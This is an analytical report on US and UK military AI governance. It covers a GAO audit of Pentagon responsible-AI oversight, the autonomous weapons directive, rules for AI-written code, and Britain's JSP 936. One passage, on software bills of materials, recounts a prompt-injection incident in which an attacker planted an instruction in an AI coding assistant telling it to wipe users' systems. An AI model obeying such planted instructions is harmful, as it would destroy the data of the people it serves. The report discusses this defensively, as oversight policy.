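The pathway didn't fill the gap, because it left most of the execution to the components. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (the October 2026 audit report) explains that the CDAO provides guidance and policy centrally, while the components carry out their lines of effort and find the people and money to do so. This arrangement makes sense because the Army and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency use AI for very different things, and a central office would know little about either. However, a component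 that is short of staff can put the work off without breaking any rule.

Nor did the pathway create a checkpoint that every weapon has to pass. Line 1.4.1 only asks the CDAO to explore whether the department needs a procedure for reviewing its warfighting capabilities against the principles, and to consider how far such a review would delay fielding. (Autonomous weapons have a review of their own under Directive 3000.09, which is binding.)

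The CDAO, which oversees this work, also has two jobs that can conflict. Its officials told GAO that its Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. An office that has to both speed up a project and check it will sometimes have to choose between the two. The lifting-equipment firm avoided this problem by having a quality manager who did not report to the head of design.

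The department's inspector general had already reported in November 2024 that the CDAO was overdue in issuing its AI policy and a plan to implement the department's AI adoption strategy. As a result, the rest of the department lacked a clear definition of the CDAO's role, and the CDAO and the Chief Information Office were unsure how to divide the work.

### The audit of October 2026

At the Senate's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how DoD was implementing and overseeing its responsible AI guidance. GAO examined the department's records, spoke to officials and surveyed ten components about one AI project each. It published the results on 14 October 2026.

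The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Their projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026. They told GAO the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). That is a problem because nobody can check a system that isn't on the list.

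The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. The main results were:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the project in an operational environment | 6 had identified risks, 4 had not |
| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 reported that there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | 9 had established them or begun to |
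| Oversight activities set out in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

Press accounts differ on the second row. NPR writes that the projects' requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that they conflicted with the tenets. EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched them. A project can lack requirements drawn from the tenets without having any that contradict them. Such a project may even be well tested under ordinary weapons rules, but its supplier has no contractual reason to meet the tenets, and testers have no requirements to use in checking whether it does.

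Six of ten teams had found risks in using their systems in the field. This is less alarming than it sounds, because careful teams find risks before deployment. The other four teams deserve at least as much attention, since either their projects were harmless or too new to assess, or nobody had looked hard enough for risks.

The answers about monitoring raise the most concern about the governable principle. AI that recognises targets can get worse without anyone touching the software, for instance when an enemy repaints its vehicles or the season changes. Unless someone monitors the outputs, nobody will know when to switch the system off. Line 2.2.3 of the pathway addressed this problem, but three years later three of the ten officials couldn't say whether their projects would include such monitoring.

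Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which is a fair defence. An official with a prototype may not know who will monitor a product that might never leave the laboratory. But the pathway's stated goal for buying AI is to consider risks from the start, since sensors and logging are cheaper to design in than to add later.

Some components named practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks. The Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An engineer can't fill in a data card about data the supplier won't describe, so this weakens the traceable principle whatever the component does. The pathway proposed negotiating for data rights in the contract.

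### How much ten answers can tell you

GAO cautions that its survey of ten projects cannot be generalised to the rest of the department. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true share of all projects. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the 378 uses by 30% and conclude that more than a hundred Pentagon systems have no monitoring plan.

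The answers are also self-reports. GAO asked officials about their projects rather than testing the systems, for example by running a target-recognition system to see how it fails. Officials who know that Congress will read the results have some reason to make their projects look good, so the actual state of the projects could be worse than they reported.

The survey ended by mid-August 2025, before the department's push for speed in January 2026, so its answers don't show whether that push changed anything. GAO says its project summaries were current only through March 2026.

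The survey shows that the tenets had not reached every project. Four years after the memo, officials in four different components each described a project with no requirements that matched the tenets. Because the projects were spread across components, the gap is harder to dismiss as one office's carelessness. Still, every component had taken at least one step on governance for its project, so the memo was not entirely ignored.

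GAO's other findings come from the CDAO's records and officials, so they don't depend on the sample and are the stronger part of the audit. Three of them concern things the Pentagon had specifically called for in the pathway.

The first line of effort in the pathway, 1.1.1, was to staff the CDAO's Responsible AI office fully. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 only three were filled, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven during the current reorganisation.

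Under the pathway, the Working Council was also supposed to formalise its role through a charter, but in October 2026 it still had none. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, so nearly all of GAO's survey took place during the gap. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems in those months that collaboration could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks from the pathway, and the Air Force struggled to find out what other components were doing while it built its own governance system. GAO warned that the council could stop meeting again without a charter that fixes how often it meets.

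Line 1.1.3 called for the CDAO to develop metrics of how far the department had adopted responsible AI. The CDAO counted finished tasks, and in April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines were still incomplete, a completion rate of about 55%. The department's targets had been 76% by the end of the 2025 fiscal year and 84% by the end of 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The same outlet reports that GAO found no metrics for responsible AI. A count of finished tasks is a poor substitute because it gives a public-affairs strategy (line 5.2.4) the same weight as monitoring weapons after fielding. DoD could reach its 84% target and still be unable to tell Congress whether its AI had become safer.

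### What DoD agreed to do

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter defining its roles and meeting schedule, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. DoD accepted both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that DoD had carried out neither as of 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to fault it for that.

DoD's record on GAO's earlier recommendations is mixed. After one audit, DoD set up a yearly review of whether its AI strategy needs updating, and GAO accepted this as meeting the intent of its recommendation. In another recommendation, GAO asked DoD for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. DoD partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to assign job codes for the emerging AI workforce by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given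 GAO no further information.

GAO can't compel DoD to act, so in its 2026 report it suggested that Congress consider directing the department to implement GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. A legal requirement would give those tasks a much firmer basis than the memo gives the tenets, although Congress would still have to follow up.

Both new recommendations are about the organisation, and neither would require a project to monitor its outputs or put the tenets into its requirements. A council that meets regularly and a division with ten staff could help the components do both, but a project that declined the help would face no penalty.

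### The argument for moving faster

The department's leaders believe that delay is the greater danger. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable". He described military AI as a race in which the security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His AI strategy of the same month called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and sought models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

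There is a serious argument for fielding military AI quickly. GAO itself notes at the start of its report that US adversaries are investing heavily in the technology. If a tool that spots incoming drones is right nine times out of ten, soldiers who have nothing better may be safer using it today than waiting two years for a perfected version. A year-long review can also lead to deaths, which are unlikely to appear in any report on AI failures.

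The department has also defended its reorganisation on these grounds. In August 2025 it placed the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts warned that this could sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it gave the office an opportunity to move much more quickly. The change also adds a step to oversight, because serious obstacles were meant to go to the deputy secretary under the pathway, and one more official now sits between the deputy secretary and the CDAO.

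The 2022 pathway argued instead that responsible AI would let the department move faster, because commanders and soldiers hesitate to use systems they don't trust. Neither side has much evidence. GAO's findings include no project that the tenets delayed or sped up. The closest thing to evidence is that the council's lapse left no coordinating body, which made work harder for at least some components.

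The case for speed also applies better to some safeguards than to others. A long approval process delays fielding. Monitoring happens mostly after fielding, so it need not delay a system's first use. A tested way to switch the system off takes some work beforehand, but soldiers near a malfunctioning weapon have at least as much reason to want one as auditors do.

A binding rule could also allow exceptions for emergencies. DoD could issue an instruction requiring monitoring and a tested off switch for every AI weapon it fields, and let a named senior official waive either requirement in writing for an urgent operation. The tenets have no such procedure, so the department can't tell how often departures from them are due to real urgency.

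## Two binding Pentagon rules: autonomous weapons and AI-written code

DoD has two rules on AI that are more binding than the tenets. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can choose their own targets. Instruction 8430.01, which took effect on 8 September 2026, covers software, including code that developers write with AI. Everyone in the department must follow both, and each has a formal process for exceptions.

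Both rules can apply to one project. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the small reconnaissance drone that has to land safely when an enemy jams its radio link. But if the Army adds a warhead and sends the drone to search an area for one model of enemy tank, the drone needs approval as a weapon. If a developer also uses AI to write the code that lands the drone when the link fails, a person has to approve that code.

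### Which weapons need senior approval

The current text of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. The armed drone is autonomous because the operator chooses only the model and the drone chooses the vehicle.

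This definition also covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out. The directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. It doesn't ban or permit any particular type. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon mistakenly believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

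Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, which usually starts after the preliminary design review. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Fielding means any operational use, so a programme can't avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype.

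The reviewers have to verify these points:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon finishes within the time and area its operators intend, or else stops or asks for input | No separate item |
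| Risks to non-targets | The design and plan of use account for them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
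| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, readable controls and clear procedures for switching functions off |
| AI | Plans exist to follow DoD's ethical principles and the 2022 pathway | Use of the AI will be consistent with both |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For these weapons, the directive gives the ethical principles and the pathway a force they lack elsewhere. It also addresses the monitoring gap GAO found. If the officials behind an autonomous weapon don't know whether anyone will monitor it after deployment, that should be enough to stop them from fielding it.

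Approval covers a particular version of the weapon, so a new review is necessary if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from what the reviewers approved. If the Army wanted the drone to hunt artillery as well as tanks, the drone would probably need another review. Software updates are harder to classify because the directive calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly but doesn't define when a retrained target-recognition model is "substantially" different. A programme that retrains its model every few weeks will face this question each time.

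### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts four kinds of system from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend an occupied base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions
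- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The directive does not cover some systems, including mines and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

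The exemptions depend on how DoD intends to use a weapon, so the same hardware can be exempt in one use and not in another. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises DoD's definitions for this reason. Its example is a system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which can fit several definitions depending on its mode. The system needs no senior review if it protects an occupied base under an operator's supervision, but a commander who wants to use it in some other way must get approval first.

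Someone therefore has to decide whether an exemption applies. The directive requires the acquisition office to make programmes document this decision, and a working group of officials from across the department can advise them. But the group advises only when a service or agency asks, and a programme that wrongly considers its weapon exempt may never ask. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls for more clarity about who decides whether a review is necessary.

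The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four officials who take part in them requests it. The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review once the emergency is over. The lifting-equipment firm's chief engineer, by comparison, could waive a recalculation for only one job and no more than 14 days.

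The waiver removes only the senior reviews. The programme must still test the weapon realistically, obtain a legal review and design the weapon for human judgement. A programme that used a waiver and skipped its tests would be breaking the directive, but the breach could go unnoticed because the officials who would have asked for the results would no longer be involved.

### Should DoD define "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

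The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Its glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate levels". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The phrase doesn't mean that a person must approve each target, since a weapon that needed such approval would only be semi-autonomous.

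Human Rights Watch calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argues that it could even make them easier to develop. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a flow chart and a working group but no major new limits, and turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. The Clinic's argument has some merit, because such a process can make weapons easier to approve as well as easier to reject.

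The usual reply to the complaint about vagueness is that the right level of control depends on the weapon and the setting. If several missiles are approaching a ship, an operator may have only seconds, and the ship could be sunk if she had to approve each shot. She can exercise judgement earlier, by checking that no airliners are nearby before switching the defences on. But if a drone searches a town for two hours, a street that was empty at launch may be full of people when the drone finds a tank there, so the operator's judgement at launch is worth much less.

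This is a good argument against a single rule for all weapons. However, it doesn't explain why DoD can't write down the level it chose for each one. The approval of the tank-hunting drone could include a condition like this:

> The drone attacks only the tank models listed here, within an area of ten square kilometres and no more than 15 minutes after an operator last viewed the area. The company commander can recall it at any time. Any change to these limits needs new approval.

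The numbers are invented, but after a mistaken attack an investigator could compare them with the drone's flight log, which she can't do with "appropriate levels". The directive already requires reviewers to verify that the weapon keeps to a time and area consistent with its operators' intentions. It would only have to require that the approval state those limits.

### What the public knows about reviews

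Very little information about actual reviews is public. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 directive, according to Human Rights Watch. At a briefing in January 2023, a DoD official told civil society groups that he couldn't comment on individual weapons.

The 2019 finding could mean that DoD had not proposed any weapon that needed a review, that programmes had classified their weapons as exempt, or that the reviews were secret. If programmes designed their weapons to keep an operator in control so as to avoid the review, the directive had a large effect even though no weapon was reviewed, but if they misclassified their weapons, it failed. DoD could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by publishing the yearly number of reviews, refusals, exemptions and waivers,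 without naming any weapon.

The 2023 directive also required the research office and the CDAO to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the ethical principles and the pathway. Two years later, GAO's survey still found projects with no requirements aligned with the tenets. GAO didn't limit its survey to weapons, so the finding doesn't prove a breach of the directive, but it suggests that the requirements hadn't reached every project that could have used them.

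### Status in late 2026

The 2023 version of the directive, its first major update since 2012 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*), may soon be replaced. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A White House memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). Tan's article appeared on 24 July, so the deadline had passed by late October at the latest, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December.

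The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use more of these weapons. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and has set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A separate memo is meant to speed up the approval of weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons wouldn't need the senior review anyway, because they defend occupied bases and ships against equipment.

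In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the review into law, the Arms Control Association reports. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. Weapons would have to record their target selection data and logic, and DoD would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would help investigators far more than a definition of "appropriate".

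The draft would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent tester, responsible for ensuring that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so if both proposals went through, the office would have more work and far fewer staff.

None of this was law on 8 December, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill. Putting the review into a statute would matter because a deputy secretary approved the 2023 version of DoD's directive, and a successor could approve a weaker one.

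### The software instruction, duty by duty

Instruction 8430.01 is the Department of War's (the current administration's name for DoD) *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). It applies to software of any cost, though research and early prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use.

The instruction works mainly by requiring all software on DoD networks and systems to come with a package of machine-readable evidence showing what it contains, how developers built it and how secure it is. An authorising official uses this evidence when deciding whether to let a system operate. The instruction calls such evidence a "condition for operation", which makes it an acceptance check, meaning a defined test or decision that an item must pass before use.

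Six of the instruction's duties concern AI in software development. The instruction specifies only some of the records below, and the rest are the most obvious way to prove compliance.

| Duty | Record that would prove compliance | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat AI-generated code as unverified input | Review notes, test results and security scans for each change | A reviewer in the team, then the authorising official |
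| Developers and teams remain fully accountable | The name of the developer who submitted each change | The instruction names no one |
| A human approves AI-generated changes to safety- or security-critical functions | A signed approval of the exact version | The component, through a review process it designs |
| Record the models, versions and significant datasets | A list in the evidence package | The authorising official |
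| Keep non-public code out of unapproved AI tools | The tool's authorisation, usage logs and network logs | "Designated authorities" and network defenders |
| Train appropriate members of development teams | Course records that match the team list | The component |

**Unverified input.** AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Before merging it, someone has to check explicitly for security holes, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, and copyright and licence problems. The instruction also applies this to tests. This matters for the drone because an AI model that writes both the landing code and its test may make the same mistake in each. For example, both might cover only a jammed link that goes silent. If the jammer instead fills the link with noise, the drone could keep flying even though it passed the test.

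**Accountability.** Developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of AI-generated code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) interprets this as a hint that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly. But this duty has the same weakness as "humans remain accountable for AI outputs". It also makes a whole team responsible, so after a crash each member could blame another.

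**Requiring human approval** is a much better rule, because an auditor can check whether someone approved a change. But the instruction leaves the components to decide which functions are safety-critical and whether the approver must be qualified. The developer who prompted the model could apparently approve its code herself.

The evidence package must list the models that a project used, but the instruction doesn't require a label on each change that came from AI. An auditor could learn that the drone team used a particular model without learning that it wrote the landing code, so she couldn't tell whether that code needed a human's approval. A component could solve this by having a second person approve every change to a safety-critical function, whether a person or AI wrote it. Developers would then have less reason to hide their use of AI.

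Even before the instruction took effect, teams at the Navy's Dahlgren weapons centre were rejecting about 70% of AI-generated code before it reached production, the centre's software modernisation lead told GovCIO Media (*Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*). This suggests that reviewers there aren't approving code automatically, but it doesn't show how many errors remain in the code they accept. The value of human approval depends on how well reviewers can find those errors.

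**Models and versions.** The record of models resembles a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. According to Code.mil's guidance for DoD teams, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a draft of the instruction included an "AI Bill of Materials." The final text still includes the record but doesn't use that name.

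However, the record may not cover the coding tool, which can also introduce flaws. According to a March 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an attacker inserted a malicious instruction into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with over 964,000 installations, in July 2025. The instruction was for the AI to wipe users' systems, and it failed only because the attacker had made a syntax error. A team that had recorded its model but not its tool couldn't tell from the record whether it had installed the compromised version.

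Components can ask for more than the instruction requires. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends keeping versions of prompts and logging model outputs and AI agents' actions. With these records, an investigator could trace the landing code back to the request that produced it and see whether the developer had mentioned jamming.

**Non-public code.** Developers may not put non-public code, schematics or documentation into a generative AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on Department of Defense (DoD) systems. For proprietary DoD software, the supplier must also guarantee by contract that it won't share government data or use it to train outside models, and the tool must allow auditing. The DoD's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* provides the security requirements. Dahlgren's developers, for example, use an OpenAI model that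 the centre hosts internally.

This duty is the most precise of the six, since a developer either pasted the code into an unapproved tool or didn't. It is also the easiest to break undetected, because logs from an approved tool don't show what someone typed into a different chatbot. Network monitoring can catch this on a work computer, but not if an engineer photographs her screen with her own phone. Giving developers a good approved tool probably prevents more breaches than monitoring does, because they then have no reason to use another one.

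Components must train "appropriate members" of development teams on these rules, on common flaws in AI-generated code and on the risks to intellectual property. The instruction sets no deadline, length or test. A component could comply by showing a half-hour video, and course records would prove only that people had watched it. A better test would be to give developers AI-generated code with known flaws and count how many they find.

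The instruction also sets requirements for software that contains AI, as distinct from software that developers write with AI. For each such capability, components must set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. The pathway had only asked offices to write guidance on this, and DoD has now made it binding for software. Components still choose the benchmarks, so a weak one could satisfy the rule.

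### How the two rules compare

The directive states precisely who decides and when, but only vaguely what they should decide. The instruction is more precise about what developers must do, but often doesn't say who must do it or check it.

| Condition | Directive 3000.09 | Instruction 8430.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Named duty-holder | Specific senior officials for each review | Mostly whole components or teams |
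| Observable duty | Yes for holding the reviews, no for "appropriate" judgement | Yes for recording models and approving changes, no for accountability |
| Record | Documentation of exemptions, but no set form for approvals | The evidence package |
| Checker with authority | The senior reviewers, and the independent tester for some programmes | Authorising officials and testers |
| Consequence | A weapon that fails the review does not go ahead | Software without evidence does not meet the condition for operation |
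| Exceptions | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need | Requests through a web portal, with no criteria in the text |

The directive's reviewers can stop a weapon, but they are not fully independent, because the under secretaries for research and acquisition are also responsible for developing and buying weapons. Requiring three signatures helps, since the official who wants the weapon most can't approve it alone. An authorising official for software can also come under pressure to let an urgent project through. This makes the independent tester more important under both rules, and the proposed budget cut more worrying.

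Both rules rely on withholding permission, and neither sets a penalty for a person who ignores it. Military discipline and civilian employment rules could still apply, but neither text links them to a particular breach. The directive also doesn't specify what happens to a weapon already fielded without the necessary approval, although the obvious step would be to withdraw it until the review is complete.

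Suppose the developer approves the landing code without reading it, and the drone later keeps flying when its link is jammed and hits a house. Under the instruction she "remains fully accountable", but it doesn't specify whether she should lose her approval rights, retrain or face discipline, so her commander would have to decide after the crash. The lifting-equipment firm's engineers know beforehand that they will lose their approval rights until they retrain if they give one approval without a recalculation. DoD could add a similar rule to its instruction.

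## The British military's rule on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has one binding rule for AI in weapons, intelligence and personnel work. Like the Pentagon, it started from five ethical principles, which it published in June 2022 in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). In brief:

- Human-centricity: assess how an AI system affects people, for good and ill, throughout its life.
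- Responsibility: make clear which people answer for the system and how they control it.
- Understanding: ensure that the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough.
- Bias and harm mitigation: act in advance to reduce unexpected biases and harms.
- Reliability: demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

The MOD turned these principles into duties in its policy Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The current text, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Ministry of Defence, November 2024), applies to all MOD staff, from researchers to the people who operate the finished system. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest courses of action to commanders, and language models for personnel work. It excludes search engines and predictive text, as well as common office assistants if their output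 carries little risk.

### Which parts are binding

Part 1 of JSP 936 is a directive, which in MOD usage means direction that staff have to follow. Part 2 is guidance on how to comply. Only some clauses in the directive are compulsory. "Must" marks a required step, while "should" marks good practice that staff have to consider and apply as far as they can. Skipping a "must" is a breach, but a team can defend skipping a "should" on the grounds that the step didn't suit its project.

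The directive's cover note weakens the compulsory clauses somewhat. It calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance, but the note sets no deadline. The directive also allows "tailoring" where a requirement is impossible for a particular AI system, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. It names no one to approve the tailoring and sets no expiry date, so a temporary gap could easily become permanent.

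### Duties over a system's life

A target-recognition tool shows what the duties involve. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary submarine whose software can't classify a fishing boat as military or civilian, because the harpoon on board has raised its score for "military". Suppose the Royal Navy wants a similar tool to label vessels in camera images, and commanders will use the labels when choosing targets.

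These are some of the main duties that would apply:

| Stage | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess ethical risks at the outset and get legal advice | Keep plans under version control |
| Requirements | Define performance targets and analyse the hazards that AI introduces | State how tests will demonstrate each requirement |
| Data | Keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and record where data came from | Collect the verification data separately, where possible |
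| Buying | Make suppliers demonstrate their competence | Consider access to data, algorithms and models in the contract |
| Testing | Test across the intended operating conditions, including edge cases, and show that the system behaves safely outside them | Give evidence that the tests were sufficient |
| Use | Monitor performance and the environment | Have an expert check outputs that support risky decisions |
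| Updates | Test both old and new behaviour | Make sure that people understand any change in risk |

For the Navy's tool, a good hazard analysis would identify harpoons and other equipment that looks like a weapon. The verification team, which is separate from the developers, would then need images of fishing boats carrying such equipment in fog, at dusk and at long range. If the Navy tested the tool on North Sea traffic and later sent it to the Gulf, where the boats look different, it would have to test the tool again for those conditions.

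Many of the compulsory duties are still hard to check. The Navy must monitor the tool "at an appropriate rate", which could mean daily or yearly. The Navy could make this duty easier to check by having an analyst classify 200 random images each week without seeing the tool's labels. If the tool had labelled more than two of the civilian vessels as military, the squadron would have to stop using it until the verification team retested it.

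The directive only recommends that an expert check outputs, even for risky decisions. This is a strange choice for target recognition, where that check may be the last chance to save a fishing crew. But the directive requires the Navy to state where people are involved in each agreed use and who is accountable, so the Navy could make the check compulsory there.

### Rating the risk and finding an approver

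Every use of AI must have a rating for ethical risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Oversight for the whole of defence, for example by the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
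| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which can delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |

The level of approval depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all controls are in place and "working as intended". This makes sense in principle, because a dangerous tool with excellent safeguards may need less attention than a moderately dangerous one with none. But a team that overestimates its safeguards can end up with a more junior approver.

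Suppose the Navy's tool classifies 2,000 fishing boats a month and mislabels 1% of them as military. If analysts catch 95% of these 20 errors, one fishing boat a month remains on the list of possible targets. If automation bias lowers that rate to 60%, eight remain. The risk is then eight times as great, although the tool is the same, and could deserve a higher rating. The Navy should therefore measure how many errors its analysts catch before it counts their review as a safeguard.

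If the team measures this and rates the tool "major", the project would go to a defence-level committee, which would need to see the error rates, the legal advice and the reasons for using AI instead of existing technology. At this rating, the directive recommends that the team record those reasons and have them agreed. If the rating were "severe", the Second Permanent Under Secretary would have to decide.

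The directive also gives special attention to AI involved in physical attacks and to novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the MOD's AI policy team, if the ethical risk warrants top-level ownership. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this condition applies to every weapon or only to other projects, so it would be safer for the Navy to refer the tool anyway.

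Outsiders can't check how a team arrived at its rating. The MOD's ethical risk assessment toolkit is in Part 2, which is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of cards for discussing AI ethics in defence projects. Some newer guidance is public. The Defence AI Centre, the MOD's technical centre for AI, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026 to support work under JSP 936, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

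After approval, the team must reassess the risk if the project changes materially. If the tool behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Navy must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Like the Pentagon's two binding rules, the directive sets no penalty for a person who skips the assessment or keeps using the tool.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

The directive requires each main defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have done so, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force, the procurement agency Defence Equipment and Support, the Ministry of Defence Police and the nuclear weapons organisation AWE. This makes it clearer who is responsible for meeting the rule than it is under the Pentagon's tenets.

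A RAISO must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has appropriate assurance, and that people have identified and managed the risks of any trade-off between ethics and military effectiveness. Project leaders must tell the RAISO about "medium or high risk" AI. The five-level rating scale uses neither term, so project leaders have to guess whether a "moderate" tool counts.

RAISOs set up the processes by which others develop, test, certify and assure AI systems. They don't do this work themselves and aren't responsible for the assurance of individual systems. They can delegate some of their responsibilities to specialists. Most risks stay with the project, whose leader escalates the serious ones. This division makes sense because an admiral is unlikely to be the best person to examine a neural network but can make sure that the project has money for someone who is. It also means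 that the RAISO depends on what the testers and project leaders report.

If Defence Equipment and Support developed the ship-recognition tool, its RAISO would have to ensure that the Navy had proper accountability in place before the handover. The Navy's RAISO would then have to understand and accept the risk of using the tool. Without this duty, the people who use a system might never learn of a weakness that its builders knew about. A signed acceptance that mentions the harpoon problem would make it hard for the Navy to claim later that nobody had warned it.

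Each year the Navy must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, supported by auditable evidence. The directive assigns this to the organisation's executive board, while the 2025 report describes the RAISO as submitting it. For the recognition tool, the evidence could include the risk rating, the committee's approval, the verification report, the acceptance at handover and the weekly monitoring results.

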